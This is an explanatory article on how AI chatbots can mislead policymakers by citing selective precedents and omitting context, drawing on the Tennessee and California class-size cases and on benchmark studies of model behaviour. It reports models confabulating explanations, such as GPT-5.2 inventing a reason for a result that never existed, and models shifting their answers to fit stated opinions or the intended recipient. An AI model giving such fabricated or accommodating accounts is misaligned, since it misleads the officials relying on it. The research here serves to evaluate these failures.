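# Selective precedent and missing context in AI-generated policy advice

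## Why a policy that worked in one place may fail in another

Selective precedent means supporting a policy with cases where it succeeded while leaving out comparable cases where it did not. Missing context is a related fault. It means reporting a policy's result without the conditions it depended on, such as the place, population, institutions and period. People have long argued in both ways. These faults now matter for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because ministers and officials have begun to consult them about policy, and an answer with either fault can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

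Suppose an official asks a chatbot, "Will smaller school classes raise test scores here?" The chatbot might say they probably will, because in the 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned thousands of young pupils to small or regular classes, and those in small classes scored higher in every grade from kindergarten to third. This evidence is accurate, but a fuller answer would include what happened in California, which cut class sizes statewide in 1996 because of Tennessee's results. California's official evaluators could not link the later rise in scores to the smaller classes, and the state lacked the trained teachers and spare classrooms that Tennessee had. The chatbot might still favor small classes in its fuller answer, but the official would also know to check how many qualified teachers the district can hire and where it can put the extra classes.

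### Tennessee and California

Tennessee tested smaller classes before committing to a policy. *The State of Tennessee's Student/Teacher Achievement Ratio (STAR) Project* (Word, Johnston and colleagues, 1990) recounts that a state representative, Steve Cobb, wanted a well-designed study first because earlier research was inconclusive and a large cut in class size would be expensive. The STAR trial ran from 1985 to 1989 and compared small classes of 13 to 17 pupils with regular classes of 22 to 25, some of which also had a full-time aide. It assigned pupils and teachers to classes at random, so the groups should have been alike on average. A later gap in scores therefore estimates the treatment effect, which is the difference a policy makes to an outcome compared with what would have happened without it.

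Project STAR's *STAR Technical Report Part II* puts the effect of small classes on reading at 0.21 standard deviations in kindergarten, 0.34 in first grade, 0.26 in second and 0.24 in third. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, used here to compare effects on different outcomes.) In first grade the effect was 0.52 for minority pupils and 0.25 for white pupils. Roughly one third of pupils stayed in the same type of class from first to third grade. Among them, those in small classes kept their early advantage but did not add to it significantly, which complicates any claim that each further year in a small class brings a further gain.

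California's elementary classes were the largest in the country, averaging 29 pupils, when the governor signed a law to reduce class sizes in July 1996, six weeks before most schools reopened. The state offered districts $650 for each pupil from kindergarten to third grade in a class of 20 or fewer, which cost about $1 billion in the first year. The final report of the official evaluation, *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), called the results on achievement inconclusive. In 1998, 34% of third-graders in the smaller classes scored above the national median in reading, compared with 32% in the larger ones. The gap in mathematics and language was about three percentage points.

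By 2001 almost every class had shrunk, leaving the evaluators without a comparison group of large classes. They instead compared schools where later cohorts had one more year of small classes than the first cohort with schools where every cohort had the same number of years. Third-grade mathematics scores rose by 8.6 and then 5.7 points in the schools with added exposure, and by 10.3 and then 6.3 points in the schools where exposure did not change. Something else was evidently raising scores. Possible causes included California's new curriculum standards, a reading initiative and a new accountability system. The evaluators could not tell whether class size had little effect or their comparison was too weak to detect a larger one.

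Bohrnstedt and Stecher also set out how the two states differed.

| Condition | Tennessee's trial | California's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Class size | 13–17, against 22–25 | 20 or fewer, down from an average of 29 |
| Scale | About 6,000 pupils in some 80 schools | Almost 1 million pupils in the first year |
| Teachers | No shortage | Share without full credentials rose from 1.8% to 12.5% by the second year |
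| Classrooms | Schools had space | About 18,000 new rooms needed at once |
| Pupils | About 75% white, most others African American | 48% Hispanic; more than one in three learning English |

A "small" class in California had 20 pupils, which was closer to Tennessee's regular class than to its small one, so California never quite tried the policy that Tennessee had tested. The figure for teachers in the table is an average over very unequal schools. By 1998–99, the share of teachers without full credentials had reached 21.2% in the schools with the most low-income pupils, compared with 4.3% in those with the fewest. Tennessee's gains had been largest among minority and inner-city children, and California ran short of qualified teachers in schools much like theirs.

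California's programme is the standard example of missing context, but retellings often leave out context too, changing "inconclusive" to "failed". Class Size Matters, a group that campaigns for smaller classes, objects in *The Evidence from California* that at least eight controlled studies of the programme all found significant gains. The group has an interest in that count, but the official evaluation also found a small positive association in 1998. A fair answer to the official's question would describe California's effect as small or uncertain.

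A counterexample is a comparable case in which the same policy had no effect or the opposite effect. Austin, Texas, is a clearer counterexample than California. Bohrnstedt and Stecher cite research on 15 low-performing schools there that reduced class sizes. Two made dramatic gains, while achievement and attendance stayed extremely low in the other 13. The two successful schools had also introduced new curricula, health services and more parental involvement. Anyone who cited only those two schools as proof of what small classes can do would be selecting precedents, by leaving out the other 13 schools, and omitting context, by leaving out the other changes the two schools made.

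### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

The official needs to know the external validity of the Tennessee result, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie wrote *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) about this problem. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) summarises their starting point, that a fact can be true without being relevant. An encyclopaedia of every true proposition would not help a policymaker who had not yet worked out which entries bore on the decision.

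In *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*, Joyce and Cartwright distinguish "it worked" from "it works" and "it will work here", three claims that people tend to conflate. A good randomised trial supports "it worked", but only as an average for the people enrolled, some of whom the policy may have harmed, and only relative to what the comparison group received. Even many successful trials do not by themselves establish "it works". Joyce and Cartwright compare that inference to concluding that all swans are white after looking at several samples of swans in a London park.

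Weinberger (2014), in a review of the book *Evidence-Based Policy*, lays out three premises needed to conclude that a policy "will work here." The first is that the policy had a positive effect in the source study, the study offered as a precedent. The second is that it can play the same causal role in the target setting, the place now considering the policy. The third is that the target setting has the necessary support factors, the other things that must be in place for the policy to have its effect. Even if all three are true, it follows only that the policy will help some people in the target setting, and it may still do more harm than good overall.

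California ran short of support factors, in this case teachers and classrooms. In *Will Your Policy Work?*, Cartwright compares support factors to the ingredients of a pancake, because leaving out the eggs gives no pancake at all rather than three quarters of one. The shortage could have been predicted with simple arithmetic. If a state has *B* classes and shrinks each to a fraction *r* of its old size, it needs *B*(1/*r* − 1) more teachers and the same number of extra rooms. For California, Cartwright uses 65,714 classes and a fraction of 0.78, which gives more than 18,000 of each. In a deliberately hypothetical model of the programme, Cartwright multiplies teacher quality by room quality, so a collapse in either one eliminates the gain.

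The requirement of a similar causal role is subtler, and the book's example comes from nutrition. A programme in Tamil Nadu, in India, gave food and education to the mothers of badly nourished children, and nutrition improved. The same programme in Bangladesh achieved nothing. Cartwright and Hardie's explanation is that in Bangladesh the mother-in-law controls the family's food. Weinberger writes the Tamil Nadu case as an equation, here with words in place of most symbols:

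child's health = *a*₁ + *a*₂(earlier health) + *a*₃(support factors × mother's education) + *a*₄(other causes)

Education and its support factors multiply each other, so education adds nothing where support is absent. The problem in Bangladesh is more basic, because the mother-in-law controls the food and her education belongs in the equation instead of the mother's. A policy of educating whoever controls the food would have transferred from one country to the other, but the policy of educating mothers did not.

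Weinberger finds this useful but incomplete, and the objections seem right. We can know that a policy needs good teachers without knowing how much of the effect would survive in a district with slightly fewer of them than Tennessee had. Checking for support factors is therefore more useful for ruling a policy out than for justifying it. The Tamil Nadu result also does not show which general description to apply elsewhere. "Educate whoever supervises the child" is just as abstract as "educate whoever controls the food", but could direct the programme at a different person. This suggests a fairly modest standard for a chatbot's answer. It can reasonably be expected to name the conditions that determined the results in the earlier cases, but not to calculate the effect of small classes in an unfamiliar district.

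### How much results vary

The economist Eva Vivalt tested how far results generalise, using a large collection of impact evaluations from developing countries. According to 80,000 Hours, a podcast that interviewed Vivalt, the collection held 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme. Vivalt (2020) found large differences between the effects that studies reported. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after allowing for sample size. The precedent cited in AI-generated advice is often a careful trial by researchers or a charity, while the person asking usually has a government programme in mind, so an answer based on the trial alone will tend to overstate the likely effect.

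Vivalt also found that information about the studies, such as who ran the programme, accounted for an appreciable part of the variation. An answer that leaves out such context can therefore omit information that helps predict a policy's effects. According to *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, however, Rachel Glennerster thinks generalisation is much less of a problem than Vivalt does, and doubts how Vivalt measured it. Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur (2015) are closer to Vivalt's view. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) cite Vivalt's work and Pritchett and Sandefur's for the view that social and economic effects depend on context, in *EconCausal*, a test of whether language models adjust their predictions to the setting.

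Even randomised trials of what looks like one policy can produce opposite results. In a review of safety regulations and fatal injuries at work that Cartwright cites, one trial found a fall of 1.4 standard deviations and another a rise of 2.39. But Cartwright warns that such trials are often less alike than they look. Programmes that succeed in American trials often show no effect in British ones, because the British comparison group already receives better social services. Deciding whether a failure elsewhere is comparable therefore takes judgement, and an answer that lists every failure, comparable or not, is no more useful than one that lists none.

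### Neither fabrication nor party bias

Language models sometimes invent studies or figures. Readers can catch these by checking sources, but a source check won't reveal a problem in an answer that cites only the Tennessee trial, because the trial took place and the numbers are right. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the use of automated systems in Germany and Switzerland, makes the same point about officials, who may carefully check an answer for errors and still not notice how the chatbot chose its sources.

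Selective use of precedent is a different problem from party-political slant, and a test that measures only whether a model leans left or right would miss most of it. An answer can favour small classes, charter schools or a higher minimum wage without following any party's programme. It can also argue against action. An opponent of small classes, for example, could cite California and Austin and omit Wisconsin, where a programme in high-poverty schools cut classes to 15 pupils per teacher, added a demanding curriculum and teacher training, and produced significant gains.

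### Where selection could enter a chatbot's answer

A developer first trains a language model on a very large amount of text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly. Further training steers the model towards answers that people, or other models standing in for them, have rated highly. When a user asks a question, many chatbots also search the web and give the model the pages they find. The model then writes its answer a fragment at a time, based on its training, any retrieved pages and the exact wording of the question.

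Selection could enter through the training text, human ratings or search results. If the written record contains many more accounts of Tennessee's success with small classes than of California's unclear results, the training text will be lopsided. Raters may prefer a short, confident answer to one full of conditions. A search for "benefits of small classes" will mostly return pages about benefits. These routes are plausible, but showing that any of them affects a particular model requires an experiment.

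Early evidence from AlgorithmWatch suggests that the wording of a question can change a model's policy advice. Its researchers asked models which policy the evidence most strongly supported, and varied the politician the answer was for. In one case, switching between a centre-left and a centre-right German politician reversed the verdict, even though the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer. A fixed lean to the left or right cannot explain that reversal. Similar changes in other tests had no such effect, and the researchers describe the work as small-scale and preliminary.

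### Ministers and officials who use chatbots

The best-documented cases come from Britain and Germany, and AlgorithmWatch has collected many of them. *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Most were simple, but in one he asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were adopting AI so slowly, a causal question clearly relevant to policy. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by what it offered, including specific wording.

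Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Anthropic's Claude. He gives the chatbot loose thoughts, asks it for structure and two or three more ideas, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

Many civil servants use AI tools. Redbox, a British government tool for research and summarising documents, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. The government was winding it down by October, partly because commercial products had become easy to get, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 staff. Official guidance for these users mostly covers the risks of invented facts and discrimination. *How can we leverage LLM chatbots to support policymakers*,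 from The People Lab at Harvard, describes PolicyBot, a more specialised tool meant to coach policymakers in judging whether evidence applies to their own setting. Studies of its use are planned for summer and autumn 2026.

Little is known about what officials type into these systems. After the release of Kyle's prompts, the British government rejected requests for broader lists as "vexatious", so outsiders cannot tell how often officials ask a chatbot whether a policy will work, or what its answers leave out.

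## Experiments that give a model a precedent from elsewhere

Outsiders cannot see what officials ask chatbots, so the best evidence on how models handle precedents comes from experiments in which researchers supply the precedent. They show a model a study's result from one setting, describe a second setting, and ask what the policy would do there. The risk is over-transfer, which means applying a source study's result to a target setting where it does not hold. For example, a model would be over-transferring if it were shown the gains from small classes in Tennessee and predicted the same gains for California.

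The main experiment of this kind is EconCausal, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with recorded answers) that Lee and colleagues built from published research. Its October 2026 version contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in economics and finance.

### Building the questions

Lee and colleagues took papers from 1991 to 2025 from the working paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation, and kept the 5,006 that later appeared in one of five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to read each paper three times and list its causal claims, each as a treatment, an outcome and a direction. They kept the claims that appeared in at least two of the three readings. Further passes removed theoretical papers and summarised the setting of each claim in at most 100 words, covering the period,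 place, population and institutions.

Three other models then scored every claim from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including whether the direction matched the authors' preferred estimate, whether the paper had identified a cause and not just a correlation, and whether the summary revealed the answer. Filtering on these scores removed 27.3% of the claims.

Each remaining finding has one of four labels. "Increase" and "decrease" mean a statistically significant effect in that direction. "None" means no statistically significant effect, and "mixed" means the effect differed between groups or equally central results pointed in opposite directions.

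Three economics professors checked 206 claims within their own areas of expertise. They approved 83.5% of all the claims and 86.6% of those that passed the final filter. Some of their rejections among the remaining 13% or so concerned wording or whether a claim was central to its paper, but the answer key must also contain some wrong labels, and a model that answers one of those questions correctly is marked wrong.

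### One question in three versions

In the first task, which has 1,807 questions, a model receives a setting, a treatment and an outcome, and must give the label. The second task has 415 pairs, each of which adds a precedent, a comparable finding from a different paper, with its setting and label. In Lee and colleagues' example, insurance subsidies raised take-up in a field experiment in the Chinese province of Jiangxi, and the model must predict their effect in a subsidised insurance exchange in Massachusetts. The third task repeats each pair three times, giving the precedent a different wrong label each time.

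The paper's appendix shows one item in all three versions. The treatment is an expansion of government spending and the outcome is aggregate output. The target setting is the United States, mostly between 1981 and 2008, with spending financed by borrowing and a central bank that accommodates it instead of raising interest rates to offset it. In the first version, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answers that output increases. In the second, it is also given a study of American data from 1955 to 2014, which used a structural model of the economy to estimate the effect of spending under two combinations of monetary and fiscal policy. That study is labeled "increase", and GPT-5.2 gives the same answer as before.

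For the third version the researchers change the precedent's label to "decrease" and leave the rest alone. GPT-5.2 sticks to "increase", so the false label did not pull it over. Its explanation is less reassuring. It attributes the negative result to the policy regime in the earlier study and says that the target setting is different. But the earlier study had no negative result, and the model supplied a sensible-sounding contextual reason for something that never happened. An official should therefore not take a fluent account of why two places differ as evidence that the chatbot has found the difference that matters. (Lee and colleagues do not print the recorded answer for the target, so the item illustrates the procedure and not a scored success.)

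This item also shows a weakness in how the studies were paired. Both studies cover the same country in overlapping decades, and they differ at least as much in method as in setting. Lee and colleagues paired studies that had a shared subject code, some similarity in wording, and a rating of at least 2 out of 3 from another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the treatments, the outcomes and the relation between them. A rating of 2 allows differences in how intense a policy was or how researchers measured its outcome, so a class of 15 and a class of 20 could well count as the same treatment. Paired studies may therefore disagree because of the setting, the method, the exact policy or chance, and a model cannot be expected to predict a disagreement whose cause is missing from both summaries.

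### What the precedent adds and what it costs

The most informative comparison in EconCausal is between the average accuracy of 19 models with the precedent and their average accuracy with only the target setting.

| What the model sees | Pairs where source and target agree | Pairs where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Target setting and precedent | 87.74% | 44.27% |
| Target setting alone | 83.32% | 55.81% |

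The 43-percentage-point gap in the first row overstates over-transfer. Models that never see the precedent still do 27.5 points worse on the disagreeing pairs, presumably because those pairs contain more null, mixed and surprising results. The precedent accounts for the remaining 16 points, raising accuracy by 4.4 points where it agrees with the target and lowering it by 11.5 where it does not.

Source and target share a label in 70.12% of the pairs, so a program that always copied the precedent's label would score 70.12%. The 19 models averaged 74.75%, and five scored below the copying program. An overall accuracy in the seventies is therefore almost no evidence that a model can judge whether a precedent applies to the target. Pairs with different labels are more revealing, because copying scores zero on them.

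Weighting the table by the share of each kind of pair gives about 74.7% with the precedent and 75.1% without it. On average, the models gained nothing from seeing a comparable study published in a leading journal. Whether a precedent helps depends on *p*, the share of precedents that point the same way as the target. The gains and losses balance when

4.42*p* = 11.54(1 − *p*), or *p* ≈ 0.72.

If fewer than about 72% of precedents agree with the target, these models do better without them. This threshold is based on fixed values for the two averages, which would change slightly with a different set of pairs. The share of precedents that agree is also unknown for the policies officials ask about, and papers from eight elite journals are a poor guide to it.

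Any extra example might disturb a model's answer, because it lengthens the prompt and displays a label that is easy to repeat. An experiment can check for this with a placebo, an unrelated study with the same layout and its own label. If the placebo harmed the answers as much as a related study did, the fault would be a general tendency to copy labels. Only harm beyond the placebo's would count as misuse of a precedent.

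The third task isolates the label's effect more directly, because the three versions of a pair differ only in the false label. In 48.82% of cases, a model changed its answer at least once across the three versions. Its answers matched the displayed label 32.29% of the time, compared with 17.01% when the researchers shuffled the labels and kept the answers fixed. The difference of about 15 points (95% confidence interval 13.5 to 17.1) is the effect of the label itself.

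It is reasonable for a precedent to have some influence on a model's answer, since a careful economist who learned that a policy had failed in a similar place would also become less confident about it. But the losses on disagreeing pairs show that the models gave the label too much weight, even though the prompt mentioned that the examples might have different signs.

Each disagreeing pair has three possible wrong answers, and only one of them repeats the precedent's label. For example, if the precedent found a decrease and the target found no effect, a model that answers "increase" is wrong but has not copied the precedent. The true rate of over-transfer is therefore below the 55.73% error rate on disagreeing pairs.

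### Large differences between models

The 19 models are far apart on the disagreeing pairs. In this selection, the figures for agreeing pairs follow from the other two columns.

| Model | All pairs | Agreeing pairs | Disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3% | 84.9% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9% | 89.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.4% | 96.9% | 28.2% |
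| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% | 96.9% | 13.7% |

Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the agreeing pairs by copying almost every precedent. An evaluator who tested only precedents that transfer would rank it joint first in this table with GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal overall scores, but GPT-4o mini relies much more on the precedent.

The estimates are rough because they rest on only 124 disagreeing pairs. The 95% interval is 72.5% to 88.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7.3% to 21.7% for Qwen3 8B, so the highest and lowest scores clearly differ, but many in the middle do not. The 12 proprietary models averaged 50.7% and the seven open ones 33.2%. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests that over-transfer is no longer a major weakness in some models, though it remains a greater risk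 for officials who use cheap or older ones.

The best-scoring models may have done well because they remembered the papers. A model that recalls the target study can ignore the precedent without working out how the settings differ, which does not help an official whose question has no published answer yet. Lee and colleagues tested recall on 68 items from the first task by asking models to name the paper from its setting, treatment and outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly gave the title, at least one author and the journal for 77.9% of the items. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 26.5%, and the open models averaged 0.6%.

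Memory probably does not explain most of the results, though. Models were not consistently more accurate on papers they could identify. Lee and colleagues also assembled 101 newer pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025. Average accuracy was 72.17% on these pairs, compared with 74.75% on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell further, from 90.60% to 82.18%. The newer pairs come from a wider range of journals, so the drop may have causes other than memory, but 82% is a safer estimate than 91% of Gemini's accuracy on unfamiliar cases.

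### Trouble with null results

Models were worst at recognising that a policy had no detectable effect. Averaged over the three tasks, with economics and finance counted separately in the first, they identified 77.6% of increases, 64.0% of decreases, 35.2% of mixed results and 19.16% of null results. On finance questions without a precedent, they identified 10.02% of null results.

This matters for selective precedent because a counterexample is often a case in which a policy had little effect. California's official evaluation would probably be labeled "none". A model with this weakness will tend to predict an effect from almost any policy, whatever information it has about other places.

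Overall accuracy hides the problem because increases are the most common result in the data. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the test, got 57.0% of the economics questions right. But its macro-F1, a score that gives each of the four labels equal weight, was only 18.3%, almost exactly what a program would get by always answering "increase".

However, the label "none" covers both precise estimates close to zero and noisy estimates from studies too small to detect a real effect. A model that answers "increase" for a study of the second kind has failed to predict the published result but may still be right about the policy. The 19.16% therefore does not measure how often models predict an effect where none exists. Better labels would separate the two kinds of estimate.

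### Less context and more context

Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without any setting, giving it only a treatment and an outcome from the first task and adding "unknown" to the possible answers. GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 6.8% of economics questions and 9.4% of finance questions. For the rest, it gave an effect without knowing the country, the decade or the people concerned. This is close to a pure case of missing context, although GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers did not run this check on newer ones. Its confidence did not warn of errors either. When the setting was restored, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on null results in finance was 0.839, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

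Raising the limit on each summary from 100 to 300 words increased average accuracy on the 415 pairs by only 0.66 percentage points. GPT-5.2 gained 2.9 points and Qwen3 14B gained 10.8, while GPT-4o lost 5.5 and Qwen3 8B lost 7.7. Length was evidently not the main obstacle. But a longer summary helps only if it contains the decisive fact, and a 300-word summary of the nutrition programme in Bangladesh could describe the villages, the rations and the budget without mentioning that mothers-in-law control the food.

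Telling the open models to use the examples only as background and to judge by the target setting made little difference. Their average macro-F1 on the pairs was 39.1% with this instruction, compared with 39.7% under the standard prompt. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that most models lean towards government intervention on 1,056 politically contested findings, and supplying one example does not remove that lean either.

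It would help to know how well people do on the same questions, but Lee and colleagues gave only some of them to a small number of economists. The economists all answered some of the same questions, and each also answered some that the others did not. The questions covered topics the economists had met before but were not limited to their own subfields. The sample is too small to rank economists against models or establish the best achievable score. Even if the economists agreed on an answer, it could be wrong or unsupported by the summary. The models' score of 44% on the disagreeing pairs is poor beside their 56% without a precedent, but a human expert reading the same 200 words might not do much better.

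### Direction, size and choice

EconCausal probably understates one part of the problem. Its labels record direction and statistical significance but not size, so effects of 0.34 and 0.03 standard deviations are both an "increase" if each is significant. Much of the variation Vivalt found between studies was in the size of the effects. If an official budgets for Tennessee's gain and gets a tenth of it, that is over-transfer, but EconCausal would still score a model as correct for predicting "increase" in both places.

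The format may overstate another part of the problem, because a model in the experiment must choose one of four labels, while a chatbot can reply that small classes will probably help if the district can hire enough qualified teachers. If allowed to write a paragraph instead, a model that picked the wrong label might have given useful advice or confidently defended the wrong answer, and the benchmark results don't show which.

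More importantly for selective precedent, EconCausal supplies the precedent, so it doesn't measure which precedents a model would choose itself. A chatbot answering an official's question about class sizes must first decide whether to mention Tennessee, California, Austin or all of them. A model could score perfectly on EconCausal and still mention only successes when it has to find its own cases. Selective precedent and missing context would also compound each other, because a reader who sees one favourable precedent, with its result applied unchanged to a new setting, has no counterexample to prompt a second look.

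### Recorded outcomes against the facts of a case

A precedent contains an outcome and a set of circumstances. EconCausal falsifies only the outcome, whereas *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies both. The paper studies refunds and insurance claims, where a company's system may look up similar past cases and show them to a model along with the written rules. These decisions involve no policy effects, so the experiment bears on government advice only by analogy, but it shows more clearly than EconCausal which part of a precedent influences the model.

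In one example, a customer asks Steam, an online games store, to refund a cooperative game. The customer bought it nine days earlier and had played for three hours when an update removed the online mode that the store had advertised. Steam guarantees refunds within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, was given this request with three similar past cases. When those cases were marked "deny", it refused the refund in all six attempts. When the researchers changed only those three decisions to "approve", it granted the refund in all six and cited the past cases as a reason.

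The full experiment used 65 requests under paraphrased rules from nine real companies and agencies. All were close calls, which DeepSeek had sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases. Each request had two sets of near-copies, one altered so that the rules favoured approval and the other so that they favoured denial. Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek each set with the recorded decision "approve", with "deny" and with no decision. These are the rates at which DeepSeek approved the new request.

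| Decision shown on the past cases | Past facts favour approval | Past facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| No decision shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by 41.7 percentage points on average. But when the past cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request 26.2 points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with approval rising 32.7 points in the first comparison and falling 21.0 points in the second.

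One explanation is that the model notices what the new request lacks. Next to three customers who played for under two hours, a customer who played for three hours seems to fall outside the rules. The other explanation is a contrast effect, in which strong cases make the model stricter about later requests. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that the facts simply correct the model's mistakes. Three human annotators judged 40 of the requests without seeing the past cases. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests the annotators would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. With about 20 requests in each group, the comparison is imprecise, but in the first group the facts clearly moved the model away from the annotators' judgments.

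If models treat policy precedents in the same way, telling a model that small classes "worked in Tennessee" would make it more favourable to them elsewhere. A full description of Tennessee's schools might make it less favourable, by drawing attention to the teachers and classrooms that another district lacks. That could help an official, provided the model picks up the differences that matter, but Yao and colleagues' human comparison gives some reason to doubt that it would.

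Recorded decisions also had more influence when the past cases closely resembled the new one. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of the request itself, switching their decisions moved approval by 42.7 points. With near-copies of a different request under the same rules, the shift was 9.0 points, with an interval that reached zero. The effect of the facts was 29.0 points in the first condition and 22.3 in the second, a difference too small to establish. Policy precedents are rarely near-copies of the new case, so their influence may be weaker, though the displayed label still moved models' answers in EconCausal, where the paired cases are only broadly comparable.

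Past decisions also have more influence on close calls. For 72 cases outside the original selection, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, switching the decisions on another request's past cases moved approval by only 4.0 points. Allowing the model to reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a separate run on invented companies' rules, the effect was 37.5 points with reasoning and 55.1 without. Part of that reduction may have occurred because reasoning also made DeepSeek much stricter, cutting its approval rate without past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%. Questions about whether a policy will work are mostly close calls on the evidence, the kind of case where a recorded outcome has the most influence.

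Yao and colleagues tested a remedy for past decisions that were wrong to begin with. They corrupted a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases and had a model re-decide each retrieved case from its facts before DeepSeek saw it. On their planned measure, which also counts the checking model's own mistakes, this cut the shift in DeepSeek's decisions by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of their goal of 70%. The reduction was larger in a later analysis that counted only the influence of the corrupted records. Random corruption shifted decisions by 18.3 points when DeepSeek saw the stored decisions, and by no more than 5.9 points when a model had re-decided them. Hiding the decisions and showing only the facts left a shift of 2.9 points. But when the corrupted records were the ones that the search ranked highest, hiding the decisions left a shift of 16.7 points, compared with 4.9 to 9.8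 for re-deciding the cases.

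## Experiments on findings that contradict expectation or ideology

An official who asks whether smaller classes will raise test scores usually does not attach a study, so the model must rely on its prior expectations, meaning what its training has led it to predict about a policy before it sees evidence from a particular case. These expectations are often useful because most policies do roughly what common sense suggests. They are wrong when a policy is an exception, as counterexamples often are.

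Two studies from 2026 test models on findings that contradict expectation or ideology. One uses results that most people would find surprising, and the other uses results that supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would have predicted differently. Both measure expectations that could plausibly influence which precedents a model chooses, but neither asks a model to choose any.

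### Forty policy evaluations

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collects 40 prominent policy evaluations from 11 countries and sorts them by how well each result fits what an informed layperson would expect. Tennessee's class-size trial is an "obvious" case. In a counter-intuitive case from Israel, day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. The usual explanation is that the fine turned a moral obligation into a service parents could pay for.

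He put every case to four models, ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. In 26 cases the model had to choose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". The other 14 were yes/no questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage had reduced employment.

The models answered correctly in 79.6% of trials, but the yes/no questions inflate that figure. The models scored 98.7% on those questions, but the correct answer to all 14 is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. On the direction questions, the models scored 69.3%.

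| Model | Direction questions | Counter-intuitive direction questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 67.6% |

He compares these scores with the 33% expected from random guessing, but that baseline is too low because "no significant change" is never the correct answer to a direction question, and "decrease" is correct for 14 of the 26. A program that always answered "decrease" would score 53.8%, higher than GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2 did as well on the surprising results as on the rest, so the other three models' failures do not reflect a fixed limit of the technology.

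Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine also predicted the results. They got 65%, 63% and 63% of the 40 cases right, fewer than any of the models did. They agreed with one another only modestly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. What counts as surprising evidently depends on who is asked, so He's three categories are rough.

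### How the prompt changed the answers

| Prompt | Direction questions | Counter-intuitive direction questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | 94.0% | 85.0% | 96.1% |
| Step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% | 95.5% |
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% | 80.8% |
| Expert persona | 53.3% | 64.7% | 68.6% |
| False consensus | 34.2% | 41.6% | 57.1% |

The two best prompts asked the model to list the ways the policy might work, and any confounding factors, before answering. The expert persona prompt told the model that it was an experienced econometrician, and accuracy fell. Of the resulting errors, 65% were "no significant change", which He attributes to excessive hedging. But that answer was never correct in this test, so the test penalised all caution, including the kind an official might want. The result gives good reason not to expect much from telling a chatbot that it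 is an expert, but weaker reason to think that the persona makes its advice worse.

The results from the false-consensus prompt are more worrying. Researchers told the model that some analysts thought the policy had no meaningful effect, then asked whether it agreed. Accuracy on the direction questions fell to less than half its level with the plain question. Some of the drop may come from the prompt's awkward wording, a yes/no question followed by a request for a direction. Even so, if an official mentions in passing that advisers think a policy did nothing, the model could repeat that opinion as though it were the evidence.

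Asking a model the same question again does little to protect against these errors. When He took the most common answer from each set of ten repetitions, accuracy on the counter-intuitive direction questions rose only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models mostly repeated the same mistakes.

### Does step-by-step reasoning fail on surprising results?

He's main conclusion is that reasoning step by step, often called chain of thought, helps much less when the true result is counter-intuitive. In obvious cases, step-by-step prompting multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 17.3. That factor, called an odds ratio, was 0.278 times as large in counter-intuitive cases, or about 4.8. If a model starts with a 50% chance of being right, the first factor raises it to about 95% and the second to about 83%.

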